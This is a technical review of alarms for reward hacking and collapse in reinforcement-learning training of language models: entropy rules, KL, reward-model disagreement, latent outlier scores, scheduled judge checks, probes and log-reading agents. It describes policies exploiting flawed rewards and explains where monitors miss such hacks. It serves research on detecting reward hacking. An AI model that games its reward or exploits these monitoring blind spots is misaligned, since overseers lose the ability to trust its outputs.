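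### How to judge an alarm

Suppose a lab does 100 training runs and the policy hacks its reward in 20 of them. An alarm goes off in 16 of those 20 runs and in 24 of the 80 healthy ones. Its recall, the share of failures it detects, is 16/20, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of healthy runs in which it goes off, is 24/80, or 30%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 16/40, or 40%.

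Precision depends on how common hacking is. If a fraction $\rho$ of runs hack, and the alarm has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho\, r}{\rho\, r + (1-\rho) f}.$$

With 5 hacking runs in 100 instead of 20, the same alarm has a precision of only 12%. A lab that rarely sees reward hacking therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that sees it often.

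The chance of a false alarm during a run also rises with the number of checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 63% of healthy runs will set off at least one alarm in 100 checks. The false-alarm rate per run is therefore the one that matters to an engineer.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't measure when the alarm goes off.

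Lead time is the step at which the failure happens minus the step at which the alarm goes off, so a positive value means an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured it for a monitor that predicts when fine-tuning will push a model's misalignment above 6%. Both the predicted and the measured misalignment crossed that threshold in 24 held-out runs. The alarm came early in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint as the failure in 16 and late in 4, with a mean lead of 0.4 steps. The monitor might spare an engineer from having to measure misalignment, but it gives almost no time to prevent it.

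De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that the usual scores can be a poor measure of early warning. They studied language models that fall into repetition loops while writing a response, so the failure has a definite first token. They chose each detector's threshold on one set of responses so that it flagged at most 5% of the healthy ones. They then applied the fixed threshold to new responses and counted how many first alarms came before the loop began.

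Every looping response ran to the length limit, so a rule that flagged only the last permitted token had an almost perfect ROC-AUC even though it could never give an early warning. De Negri and colleagues also tested six simple detectors that needed no training, including one based on average entropy over recent tokens. None gave early warnings much more often than random alarms did. Probes trained on the models' internal activations did better and warned before most loops in two of the three models.

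These loops happen within a single response, not over a training run, but tests on training runs need the comparison with random alarms just as much. If every run in a test fails at step 900 of 1,000, an alarm that goes off at a random step will come before the failure 90% of the time.

### Entropy combined with two other signals

The most careful test of a rule that includes entropy used agents trained on task rewards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. It also earned a small reward whenever its prediction of what it would see next was more accurate than its previous one.

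The prediction reward could add at most 0.1 points per episode. But when every attempt in a group fails, the attempts' rewards differ only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even these tiny differences produce full-sized advantages. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller left the advantages about the same size, and the runs still collapsed.

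The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable. One collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent and completed no tasks. (The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room.)

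This is an exploit of the prediction reward, but it differs from over-optimisation in RLHF because the total reward falls along with task success. An engineer could see the damage on the ordinary reward curve, but an alarm could warn of it earlier.

Wang's alarm goes off once all of these have happened:

- policy entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%;
- average episode length has reached 95% of the limit, or 47.5 of 50 steps in ALFWorld.

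The conditions don't have to start together, because the rule takes the run's history into account. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once to fourteen other runs without changing the thresholds. It detected all three collapses among them, with lead times of 73, 53 and 13 steps. In the run with the longest lead, success collapsed at step 130, so the alarm went off at about step 57.

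The alarm went off in one of the other eleven runs, all of which were healthy by the evaluations made during training. The agent in that run was rewarded for reporting confidence in its own predictions. Its success rate was 49.5% in the small evaluations during training but 38.6% in a larger one afterwards, compared with 44.1% for ordinary training. The run never collapsed, but it may have had a real problem, so Wang counts it as at most one false alarm.

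### Three false alarms from entropy alone

Wang required all three signals partly because entropy on its own had fallen sharply in runs that did not collapse.

| Run | Entropy | What was happening | Success late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages not divided by the standard deviation | 0.095 | The agent was winning | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward normalised separately and capped | 0.094 | Prediction accuracy was falling | 31.2% |
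| Prediction trained through a separate loss, not a reward | 0.04 | Success was about to jump from 28% to 59% | 69.3% |

Ordinary training reached 49.5% by the same measure, so the run with the lowest entropy in the table did much better than normal. Stopping it at that point would have lost most of its gains.

In collapsed agents, entropy rebounded to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 in the three model sizes while success stayed at zero. An engineer who stopped the 4-billion-parameter run with the lower entropy would have stopped the successful agent, at 0.04, and kept the collapsed one, at 0.44. Wang advises monitoring the three signals jointly and never relying on entropy alone.

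The entropy condition requires only a decline, which Cui and colleagues saw in every healthy run they trained. Prediction accuracy and episode length must therefore provide most of the information that separates good runs from bad.

The extra conditions also make the rule narrower. Two 8-billion-parameter agents collapsed when prediction was trained through a separate loss. In one of them, entropy dropped from 0.45 to 0.03, which would have triggered an alarm based on entropy alone. But episodes did not run to the limit, so the three-part rule doesn't cover this failure.

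### How much the test proves

The rule detected all three failures and raised one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals include a true recall as low as 29% and a false alarm rate as high as 41%. Two of the healthy runs had helped to motivate the three-part rule, so they weren't fully independent tests of it. Five more runs with the prediction reward collapsed after the evaluation date. Wang never scored the rule on them, though they would have raised the number of failures in the test from three to eight.

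The lead times count the steps from the warning to the point where success had nearly disappeared, not to where it began to fall. In the original 4-billion-parameter run, success started falling at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. If the other runs declined at a similar pace, a warning with a 13-step lead would have come well after success began to fall.

That matters because none of Wang's attempts to revive a collapsed agent worked. Gradually removing the prediction reward saved an agent when the removal finished early, while success was still rising. A slower removal failed, even though the reward's weight had dropped by about a third by the time success began to fall. Switching off the division by the standard deviation also failed when Wang tried it 70 steps after an agent's first evaluation with no successes. An alarm in this setting is useful only if it goes off before the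 decline, and the published lead times don't show that it did so in the held-out runs.

The rule can't be copied directly into RLHF. A chat model makes no predictions about its surroundings, and a long answer doesn't suggest that it is stuck the way a 50-step episode does for an agent. An RLHF version would need other signals, new thresholds and a new test. Agents trained with the same prediction reward under PPO or RLOO did not collapse, so the failure also depends on the training algorithm.

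### Predicting hacks one prompt at a time

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tested a warning system on preference training with models about the size of GPT-2. Most of the policies trained with variants of PPO and some with DPO, all on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two language models from different companies rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 10.

Abahana compared each policy's answers to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. A pair counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose and the main judge's score fell. Of the 1,920 pairs, which covered 64 prompts, 127 (6.6%) met this definition. The rate was 14.5% for PPO without a KL penalty and zero for DPO.

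The warning system was a logistic regression that used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. These were the learned reward, the judges' scores and how much the judges disagreed, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, response length, repetition, and the diversity of words and word pairs. They did not include token entropy, so the result is only indirect evidence about entropy, through the related measures of diversity and repetition.

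| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.821 | 0.813 |
| Recall | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| Precision | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| Hacks detected, of about 38 | 30 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 150 | 13 |

The last two rows are calculated from the size of the test set, which was 30% of the comparisons. The two models have nearly the same ROC-AUC, but one detected most hacks and the other almost none. The logistic regression raised about 180 alarms, and five in six were false.

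That precision is too low for stopping a run, but the flags could still reduce the work of reviewing answers. If an engineer sent only the flagged answers to a judge, the judge would review about a third of all answers and find nearly four-fifths of the hacks. Abahana recommends using the system this way, to choose which prompts and checkpoints to examine more closely.

Part of the apparent predictive power may be a statistical artefact. The strongest predictor of a hack was a high score from the main judge at the earlier checkpoint, and a low learned reward also made one more likely. A judge that happens to give a 7 to an answer worth 6 will tend to give a lower score next time, even if quality hasn't changed. An unusually low reward will likewise tend to rise. A lower judge score combined with a higher reward meets the definition of a hack. Each judge rated each answer only once, and even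 the smallest fall in the score counted. When Abahana required changes of at least 0.2 points, the number of hacks dropped from 127 to 86.

The test also doesn't show that the system would work on a new run. Abahana split the comparisons at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test sets. The later checkpoint in one comparison is usually the earlier checkpoint in the next, so some test cases shared an answer with a training case. Of the 64 prompts, 38 produced hacks repeatedly, so a system could score well partly by learning the features of those prompts.

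The diversity measures don't support a simple entropy alarm either. More varied words predicted more hacking, while more varied word pairs and more repetition each predicted less. These features overlap, so the direction of each individual association is unreliable. But if hacked answers usually developed from narrow, repetitive ones, repetition should have predicted more hacking.

### An entropy check for over-trained checkpoints

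In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) used entropy to predict, before reinforcement learning started, whether learning would stall. They did not try to predict reward hacking. Their models wrote code and earned a verifiable reward only if the code passed every unit test.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on example solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the highest share solved within ten attempts during GRPO from 80.6% to 48.1%. The common practice of starting from the most accurate checkpoint would therefore have led to the worst result after GRPO.

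Their explanation is that a policy with little variety gives GRPO nothing to compare. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, all eight answers in a group earn the same reward with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8.$$

Such a group gives the policy no learning signal. The probability of getting one exceeds one half when $p$ drops below 8.3%. In the most heavily fine-tuned model, $p$ had fallen to 2% by step 200, and 85% of groups were then uninformative.

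The check has two stages. Before reinforcement learning, the first stage flags a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. The second flags a run if entropy falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 of a planned 400 saves 62.5% of the training steps. The table shows the results for one of three random seeds.

| Passes of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO | Fall by step 150 | Flagged by | Best result in ten attempts |
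|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither stage | 82.4% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | First stage | 76.5% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both stages | 63.6% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither stage | 58.5% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both stages | 52.7% |

The check flags the worst checkpoint, but it misses the second worst and flags the second best. Aphale and Liu also chose the thresholds using these same runs, so the table doesn't show how well the rule predicts new ones.

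A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, provided a test on new data. Average entropy was at least 0.185 nats at all four levels of fine-tuning, so the first stage flagged none of them. This was correct, since all four improved slightly under GRPO, but with no failures to detect, the test could not measure recall. The lowest average was also close to the threshold. The reported spread between seeds implies that at least one of the most heavily fine-tuned models had an entropy of 0.17 or less, and the rule would have flagged that healthy run.

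Entropy wasn't clearly the best predictor, even for Qwen. Aphale and Liu say in their conference slides that entropy beats single-attempt accuracy, but its rank correlation with the final result was +0.69, against −0.75 for accuracy. Choosing the least accurate checkpoint would therefore have worked about as well as choosing the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measured at step 10 of GRPO did better, at +0.82.

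Raising entropy artificially made results worse. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token, gave the most heavily fine-tuned version the highest entropy in the study. That version would have passed the first stage of the check, but it then reached only 21.4% under GRPO, the lowest result of all.

The measurement is also narrower than the usual policy entropy. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the answer, averaging it over 40 problems in the first stage and taking the lowest value among five problems in the second. Their threshold of 0.18 nats therefore can't be applied to entropy averaged over whole responses. The mechanism also doesn't fully apply to RLHF, because a reward model's continuous scores rarely tie.

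### Rolling back a collapsed run

*Long-MDR* offers the most fully specified response to an entropy warning. Its research agents search the web and inspect images, and a language model scores each answer against the correct one, so the score is close to true quality. Collecting the agents' attempts takes about 25 minutes per training step, so continuing a run that has stopped improving wastes a lot of time.

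The procedure works as follows.

1. Keep moving averages of entropy, $\bar H$, and of the answer score, $\bar a$, over the last $w$ updates.
2. At update $u$, compare them with their values $w$ updates earlier, and check whether
$$\bar H_{u-w} - \bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u - \bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a .$$
The tolerances $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ define a large fall in entropy and a flat score.
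3. If both conditions hold for a set number of checks in a row, stop.
4. Restore the policy and the optimiser's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and those from the collapsed run could push the restored policy back in the same direction.
5. Raise the entropy coefficient to 0.005, lower the learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$, and resume.

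The answer score in step 2 leaves out the bonuses and penalties that the agents receive for their behaviour, so changes in those can't hide a plateau.

After training resumed from step 20 in the reported run, entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation. This is evidence from a single rescue, and the two continuations differed in entropy bonus, learning rate and random variation. A third continuation from step 20 with no changes would have shown how much the rollback achieved by itself. The final agent scored 42.3% with up to 75 rounds of tool use and 35.7% with up to 50, so scores are comparable only under the same limit.

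### Why this rule would miss reward hacking

The table below describes an invented RLHF run. The last column shows how often a judge prefers the current policy's answers to those from step 300. The engineer would not normally have this figure.

| Step | Entropy per token | Proxy reward | Win rate against step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.78 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 400 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 55% |
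| 450 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.62 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 600 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 35% |
| 800 | 0.52 | 3.9 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 3.95 | 20% |

Suppose an engineer applies the rule from *Long-MDR* with the proxy reward in place of the answer score, comparing values 100 steps apart with tolerances of 0.05 nats for entropy and 0.1 points for reward. Between steps 400 and 500, entropy falls by 0.10, which meets the first condition. But the reward rises by 0.6, six times the permitted change, so the rule doesn't trigger. By step 1,000 the reward is flat, but entropy has levelled off too, so the first condition fails. The rule never triggers, and the policy ends up losing four comparisons in five.

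Such a divergence can last a long time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. The book's rewards are verifiable, but such a fall could go unnoticed for just as long in RLHF.

Reversing the reward condition, so that the alarm triggers when entropy falls and reward rises, would not help much, because both also happen in ordinary successful training.

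The remedy is also wrong for reward hacking, because a stronger entropy bonus leaves the flawed reward in place.

### A stopping rule suited to RLHF

Entropy and reward alone cannot separate hacking from improvement, so an entropy alarm in RLHF should trigger a check of true quality, and the decision should depend on the result. The rule below is an untested proposal based on the results above. It uses the invented run in the table.

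To measure entropy consistently, the engineer has the policy generate new responses to a fixed set of prompts at a fixed temperature every 50 steps, then records response length and the exact entropy per token.

Entropy often falls quickly at the start of training while the policy learns the format, so the baseline here covers steps 100 to 300. The five entropy readings in that window are 0.82, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.80.

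**Engineers should set the alarm threshold from earlier healthy runs, then freeze it.** Suppose a lab has 20 runs that judges found healthy, all with the same starting model, algorithm and clipping limits. For each run, the engineer finds the largest departure from baseline that lasted two checks in a row. The threshold is the second-largest of these 20 values, so only one healthy run would have set off the alarm. This follows De Negri and colleagues' method of fixing a false-alarm budget in advance. If the threshold is 15% and the baseline is 0.80, the alarm goes off when two successive readings are below 0.68 or above 0.92. It needs both limits because entropy fell in some over-optimised RLHF runs and rose in others.

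A lab without earlier runs has to guess the threshold. A poor guess leads to some unnecessary checks or a late alarm, but it can't stop a good run by itself.

**Checking true quality before stopping.** In the example, entropy is below 0.68 at steps 450 and 500, so the alarm goes off at step 500. The engineer pauses training and has a judge compare the current policy's responses to 400 prompts with those of the policy from step 300. The current policy wins 44% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 49%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. The baseline should be an earlier checkpoint of the same run, not the starting model, because a policy can be well past its best and still beat the model it started from.

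With only 36 prompts, the interval would have been about 28% to 60%, and the check would have been inconclusive. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking of models changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

The engineer judges the saved checkpoints between steps 300 and 500, finds that step 400 was the best, and restores it with its optimiser state. The reward needs to change before training resumes, for instance through new human comparisons that include the exploit. If the check had found the policy at least as good as it was at step 300, training would have continued with the current entropy as the new baseline.

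The judge has to be independent of the reward model, because a judge with the same bias toward long or flattering answers would rate the hacked outputs highly. It also needs to be tested on the kind of output it will judge. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared language models at spotting reward hacking, and two of them were more than 93% accurate overall. But the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the other open-ended data. One weaker model often flagged harmless responses as suspicious.

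Average scores can also hide reward hacking, as they did in 3 of the 12 settings that Abahana studied, where it showed up only in individual prompts. The average scores from Abahana's two judges moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint comparisons, so a small change in one judge's average is weak evidence. Reading the prompts whose scores fell most would help an engineer tell a real exploit from noise.

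The alarm in this example goes off at step 500, 100 steps after quality peaked, so its lead time is −100 steps. Its benefit is that training stops before the policy gets much worse. Hacks that leave entropy unchanged would not set off the alarm, so the lab still needs judge checks on a fixed schedule. With a check every 400 steps and no alarm, the engineer would have found the decline at step 800. The alarm reveals it 300 steps earlier and requires one extra check. Checks every 100 steps would also have found the decline at step 500, but with five checks instead of two.

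An entropy alarm is worth having if it takes less work than checking more often, and that depends on its precision. In Abahana's test, five alarms in six were false. At that rate, finding each hack would take six checks, or 2,400 comparisons at 400 prompts per check. Six scheduled checks would take the same number of comparisons and could also detect hacks that leave entropy unchanged.

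## How entropy compares with other signals of over-optimisation

Engineers could monitor other signals of over-optimisation instead of entropy. Some are almost as easy to measure, while others need a second model, a judge or a collection of known exploits. Most of the tests described here did not record entropy on the same runs, so the comparison is largely indirect.

### KL divergence and response length

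Measuring KL divergence requires running the reference model over every response, which training with a KL penalty already does. Without a penalty, monitoring KL adds a pass through a second model of about the same size as the policy, whereas entropy comes from probabilities the policy has already computed.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the move was an improvement. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and several proxy reward models. As KL divergence grew, the gold score fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, a reward model built to ignore features unrelated to preferences. An alarm for high KL could have stopped both runs, even though one was still improving.

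Abahana's warning system for small preference-trained models used KL divergence as one of its inputs. With the other inputs held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in KL lowered the predicted odds of a hack by 24%, whereas a high-KL alarm is useful only if the odds rise with KL. The inputs overlap, so the direction of this effect may not mean much. KL was the second most important input to the random forest, which suggests that it helps predict hacks, though perhaps not through a single threshold.

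Response length is easy to log and had a larger effect than entropy in the same regression: each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a hack by 1.6. But the simple correlation between hacking and the length of the later answer was only 0.08, so length alone would also be a poor warning sign.

Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO runs showed no sign that entropy gave earlier warning than KL divergence, but the two are more useful together. The negative of their sum is the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's text. Suppose entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.62 nats per token. If KL rises from 0.05 to 0.10, that average goes from −0.85 to −0.72, so the policy is concentrating on text that was already likely under the reference model. If KL rises to 0.40 instead, the average drops to −1.02, so the policy is concentrating on text that was unlikely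 under the reference model. A reward model is more likely to be wrong about unfamiliar text, so the larger KL rise is a better reason to have a judge check the outputs. That rise could also come from a policy learning good answers that it rarely gave before.

### Disagreement among reward models

When several reward models trained on the same comparisons give an answer very different scores, the preference data probably contains little information about answers of that kind. Running four reward models takes about four times as much compute as running one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less. It scores each answer several times with random parts of a single network switched off, and uses the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. Abahana scored each answer four times, with 10% dropout in the reward model's final part.

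Measuring disagreement between reward models misses errors that all the models share. Suppose four models score a garbled answer 4, 1, −2 and 3, and a padded answer 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.0. The standard deviation is 2.3 for the garbled answer and 0.07 for the padded one. If annotators favoured longer answers throughout the data, all four models will have learned to overrate padding, so their agreement doesn't show that the padded answer deserves its score.

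In Abahana's regression, the odds of a hack fell as uncertainty rose, by a factor of 0.85 per standard deviation, which is again the wrong direction for a warning sign. Abahana also subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during training. Hacks fell from 37 in 256 comparisons to 29 with a small penalty and 28 with a larger one, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero.

Sahoo and colleagues recorded both disagreement and entropy, but their three policies and unreliable damage score can't show which is the better signal.

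### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

A reward model converts each response into a vector of numbers, its latent representation, before producing a score. InfoRM restricts how much information this vector can hold. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training maximises

$$\ln\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \gamma \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

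where $s$ is the latent vector, which the model samples from $p(s \mid y)$, and $g$ turns it into a score. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second charges for every detail that moves the vector's distribution away from a standard Gaussian, so the model has an incentive to keep only details that help predict preferences.

Miao and colleagues noticed that over-optimised policies produced many outliers in this space. Their Cluster Separation Index, introduced in 2024, measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the supervised starting model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a successor, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which is based on a statistical test.

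The calculation has four steps.

1. Pass responses from the starting model and the current policy through InfoRM to get their latent vectors.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting model's vectors. For each policy response $s_i$, find the squared Mahalanobis distance
$$d_i^2 = (s_i - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s_i - \mu).$$
3. Find the probability $p_i$ that a response from the starting model would be at least this far from the mean. If the starting vectors are Gaussian, $d_i^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has entries.
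4. MOP is the share of policy responses with $p_i$ below 0.01.

Suppose the latent vectors follow a normal distribution with two uncorrelated entries, which have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. A response at $(4, 0)$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $16/4 = 4$. The probability of a distance at least that large is 13.5%, so the response is unremarkable. A response at $(0, 2)$ is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is $4/0.25 = 16$. The probability of a distance at least that large is 0.03%, so the response counts as an outlier. Miao and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean and cosine distance did not. They did not include policy entropy in that comparison.

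An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, but the method first discards the starting model's responses that are far from the mean, to make the rest closer to Gaussian. This shrinks the estimated covariance, which raises the MOP of an unchanged policy. If the filter kept the most typical 95% of responses in the two-dimensional example, its MOP would be about 2%. An engineer should therefore measure the starting model's MOP before choosing a threshold.

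The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much further from the starting distribution than normal ones. With an ordinary reward model, MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later, and the policy's win rate over the starting model also fell late in training. Because MOP counts outliers, its rise had to coincide with the appearance of outliers, as Miao and colleagues report it did. The GPT-4 labels and win rates are independent evidence, but they don't establish how many steps of warning MOP would give.

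MOP has an advantage over entropy and KL divergence because it stayed low while policies trained with InfoRM improved on the starting model, so real improvement did not look like hacking. Entropy gives false warnings in many healthy runs. However, MOP's result depends on InfoRM, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably correspond to hacks.

Calculating the distances takes little compute, since the vectors typically have between 64 and 256 entries. Most of the work is in training an InfoRM model and, if a different reward model supplies the reward, also running InfoRM on the monitored responses. Miao and colleagues recommend MOP for early stopping and for tuning InfoRM's parameters. An alarm based on MOP would miss a hack whose latent vector looks ordinary, for instance if InfoRM itself had learned to treat flattery as a sign of quality.

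### Regular checks of quality

The most direct approach is to measure quality at intervals and stop training when it falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a rule for cloud platforms that share processors among many customers' training jobs. The rule ends a job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. The paper reports 98.3% precision, 99.3% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate.

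These numbers all come from a simulator. In its hacking runs, the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then drops by 0.1 to 0.3. In its healthy runs, the score rises to the end, apart from noise. Because only the hacking runs have a lasting fall, a rule that looks for falling scores is bound to do well. The simulation therefore tests how well the rule copes with noise. The link between lasting falls and hacking is built in. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying real training records.

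EvalStop's reported false-positive rate is also lower than it would be for RLHF runs alone. In the same experiment, a rule that stopped every RLHF job had a reported false-positive rate of 64.5%, but it would have been 100% if only RLHF jobs were counted. The reported rates must therefore count other kinds of training job, which never hack in the simulator, as healthy cases. Working back from the published figures, EvalStop stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs, which is still low.

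The noise tests are more useful for planning. If the evaluation score is a win rate near 50%, its standard error depends on the number of judged comparisons, so each simulated noise level can be converted into the number of comparisons needed.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Comparisons per check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | about 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% |
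| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| 0.08 | about 40 | 85.3% | 77.4% |
| 0.12 | about 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% |

These figures assume that errors are independent from one check to the next. If the judge is biased towards the exploit, the score may never fall, and more comparisons won't help.

EvalStop also reacts late. With a check after every 15% of training, the second consecutive fall appears at least 15% of the run after quality peaks. The rule saved 9.9% of planned computing time at this interval and 24.1% with checks every 5%. Stopping after a single fall would be faster, but it ended 127 jobs in a simulation where only about 92 were hacking.

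Zhang and colleagues compared EvalStop with stopping at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss levelled off, but not with entropy or KL divergence. The loss rule had a recall of only 38.3%, because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in healthy and hacking runs.

### Questions and activation probes

Entropy and MOP measure changes in a policy's outputs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that a policy had learned how to exploit its reward but did not yet do so often. They trained models to write programs, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete set. A complete set measured true quality. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. The reward involved no human preferences,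 so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. Their PRIME score is the share of programs for which the policy earned at least 4 on all three questions.

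For the main 14-billion-parameter model, the PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so this lead time was not tested on new runs. But the score did help predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of outputs were hacks, those with high PRIME scores averaged 37% hacks 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

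In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a policy that was already hacking and, at step 180, switched it from the flawed reward to the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so an alarm based on PRIME would have kept going off after the run had recovered. When the flawed reward returned, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. PRIME therefore seems to measure a policy's ability to hack, which affects how quickly it could start, rather than whether it is hacking now. A more capable model might score highly before training begins.

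Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same knowledge in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For each question, they averaged the activations for programs that drew high-scoring replies and subtracted the average for those that drew low-scoring ones. These directions separated high scores from low ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. When projected onto them, the activations changed a few steps before the policy's answers did. But they took the directions from step 200, after hacking had taken hold, and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so an engineer at step 100 would not have had them. The 40-step forecast comes from asking the policy questions, so it doesn't show that activation probes can give the same warning.

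Probes may not be worth the effort when an exploit is obvious. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic with a planted flaw in the checker. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple tests of the output, such as string matching. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that signals of hacking often appear early in a response. These signals give warning within a single response, and the models studied had already been fine-tuned to hack.

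*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* records token entropy alongside activation-based hacking scores in agents that play a household game and shop online. It finds that activations alone are not enough to reduce hacking. It measures the agents after fine-tuning, so the results don't show which signal would change first during training.

All of these methods require knowing what to look for. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries to estimate how often a policy would use a known exploit while it is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It prompts the policy with reasoning that makes the exploit more likely, then corrects for the prompting. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

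### Agents that read training logs

An engineer could also have a language model read the policy's outputs and look for suspicious changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting close to RLHF, with a language-model judge that scores each answer against written criteria.

They planted a flaw in the reward by adding 0.5 points whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. They used the judge's score without the bonus as the measure of true quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the flaw in six. They dated the start of hacking to the step by which both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the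 planted feature had passed a threshold. Because the choice of threshold affects the date, they also report a range.

The detector is an agent that sees the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, then narrows down when the exploit began.

| Planted feature and dataset | Start of hacking (range) | Agent's estimate |
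|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Particular words, instruction following | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Fixed format, instruction following | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Blessings, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

Four of the six estimates fall within the range, and the other two miss it by 5 and 6 steps. General coding agents given the same logs were less accurate. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six hacks, because a stock phrase looks harmless until someone compares it with earlier answers.

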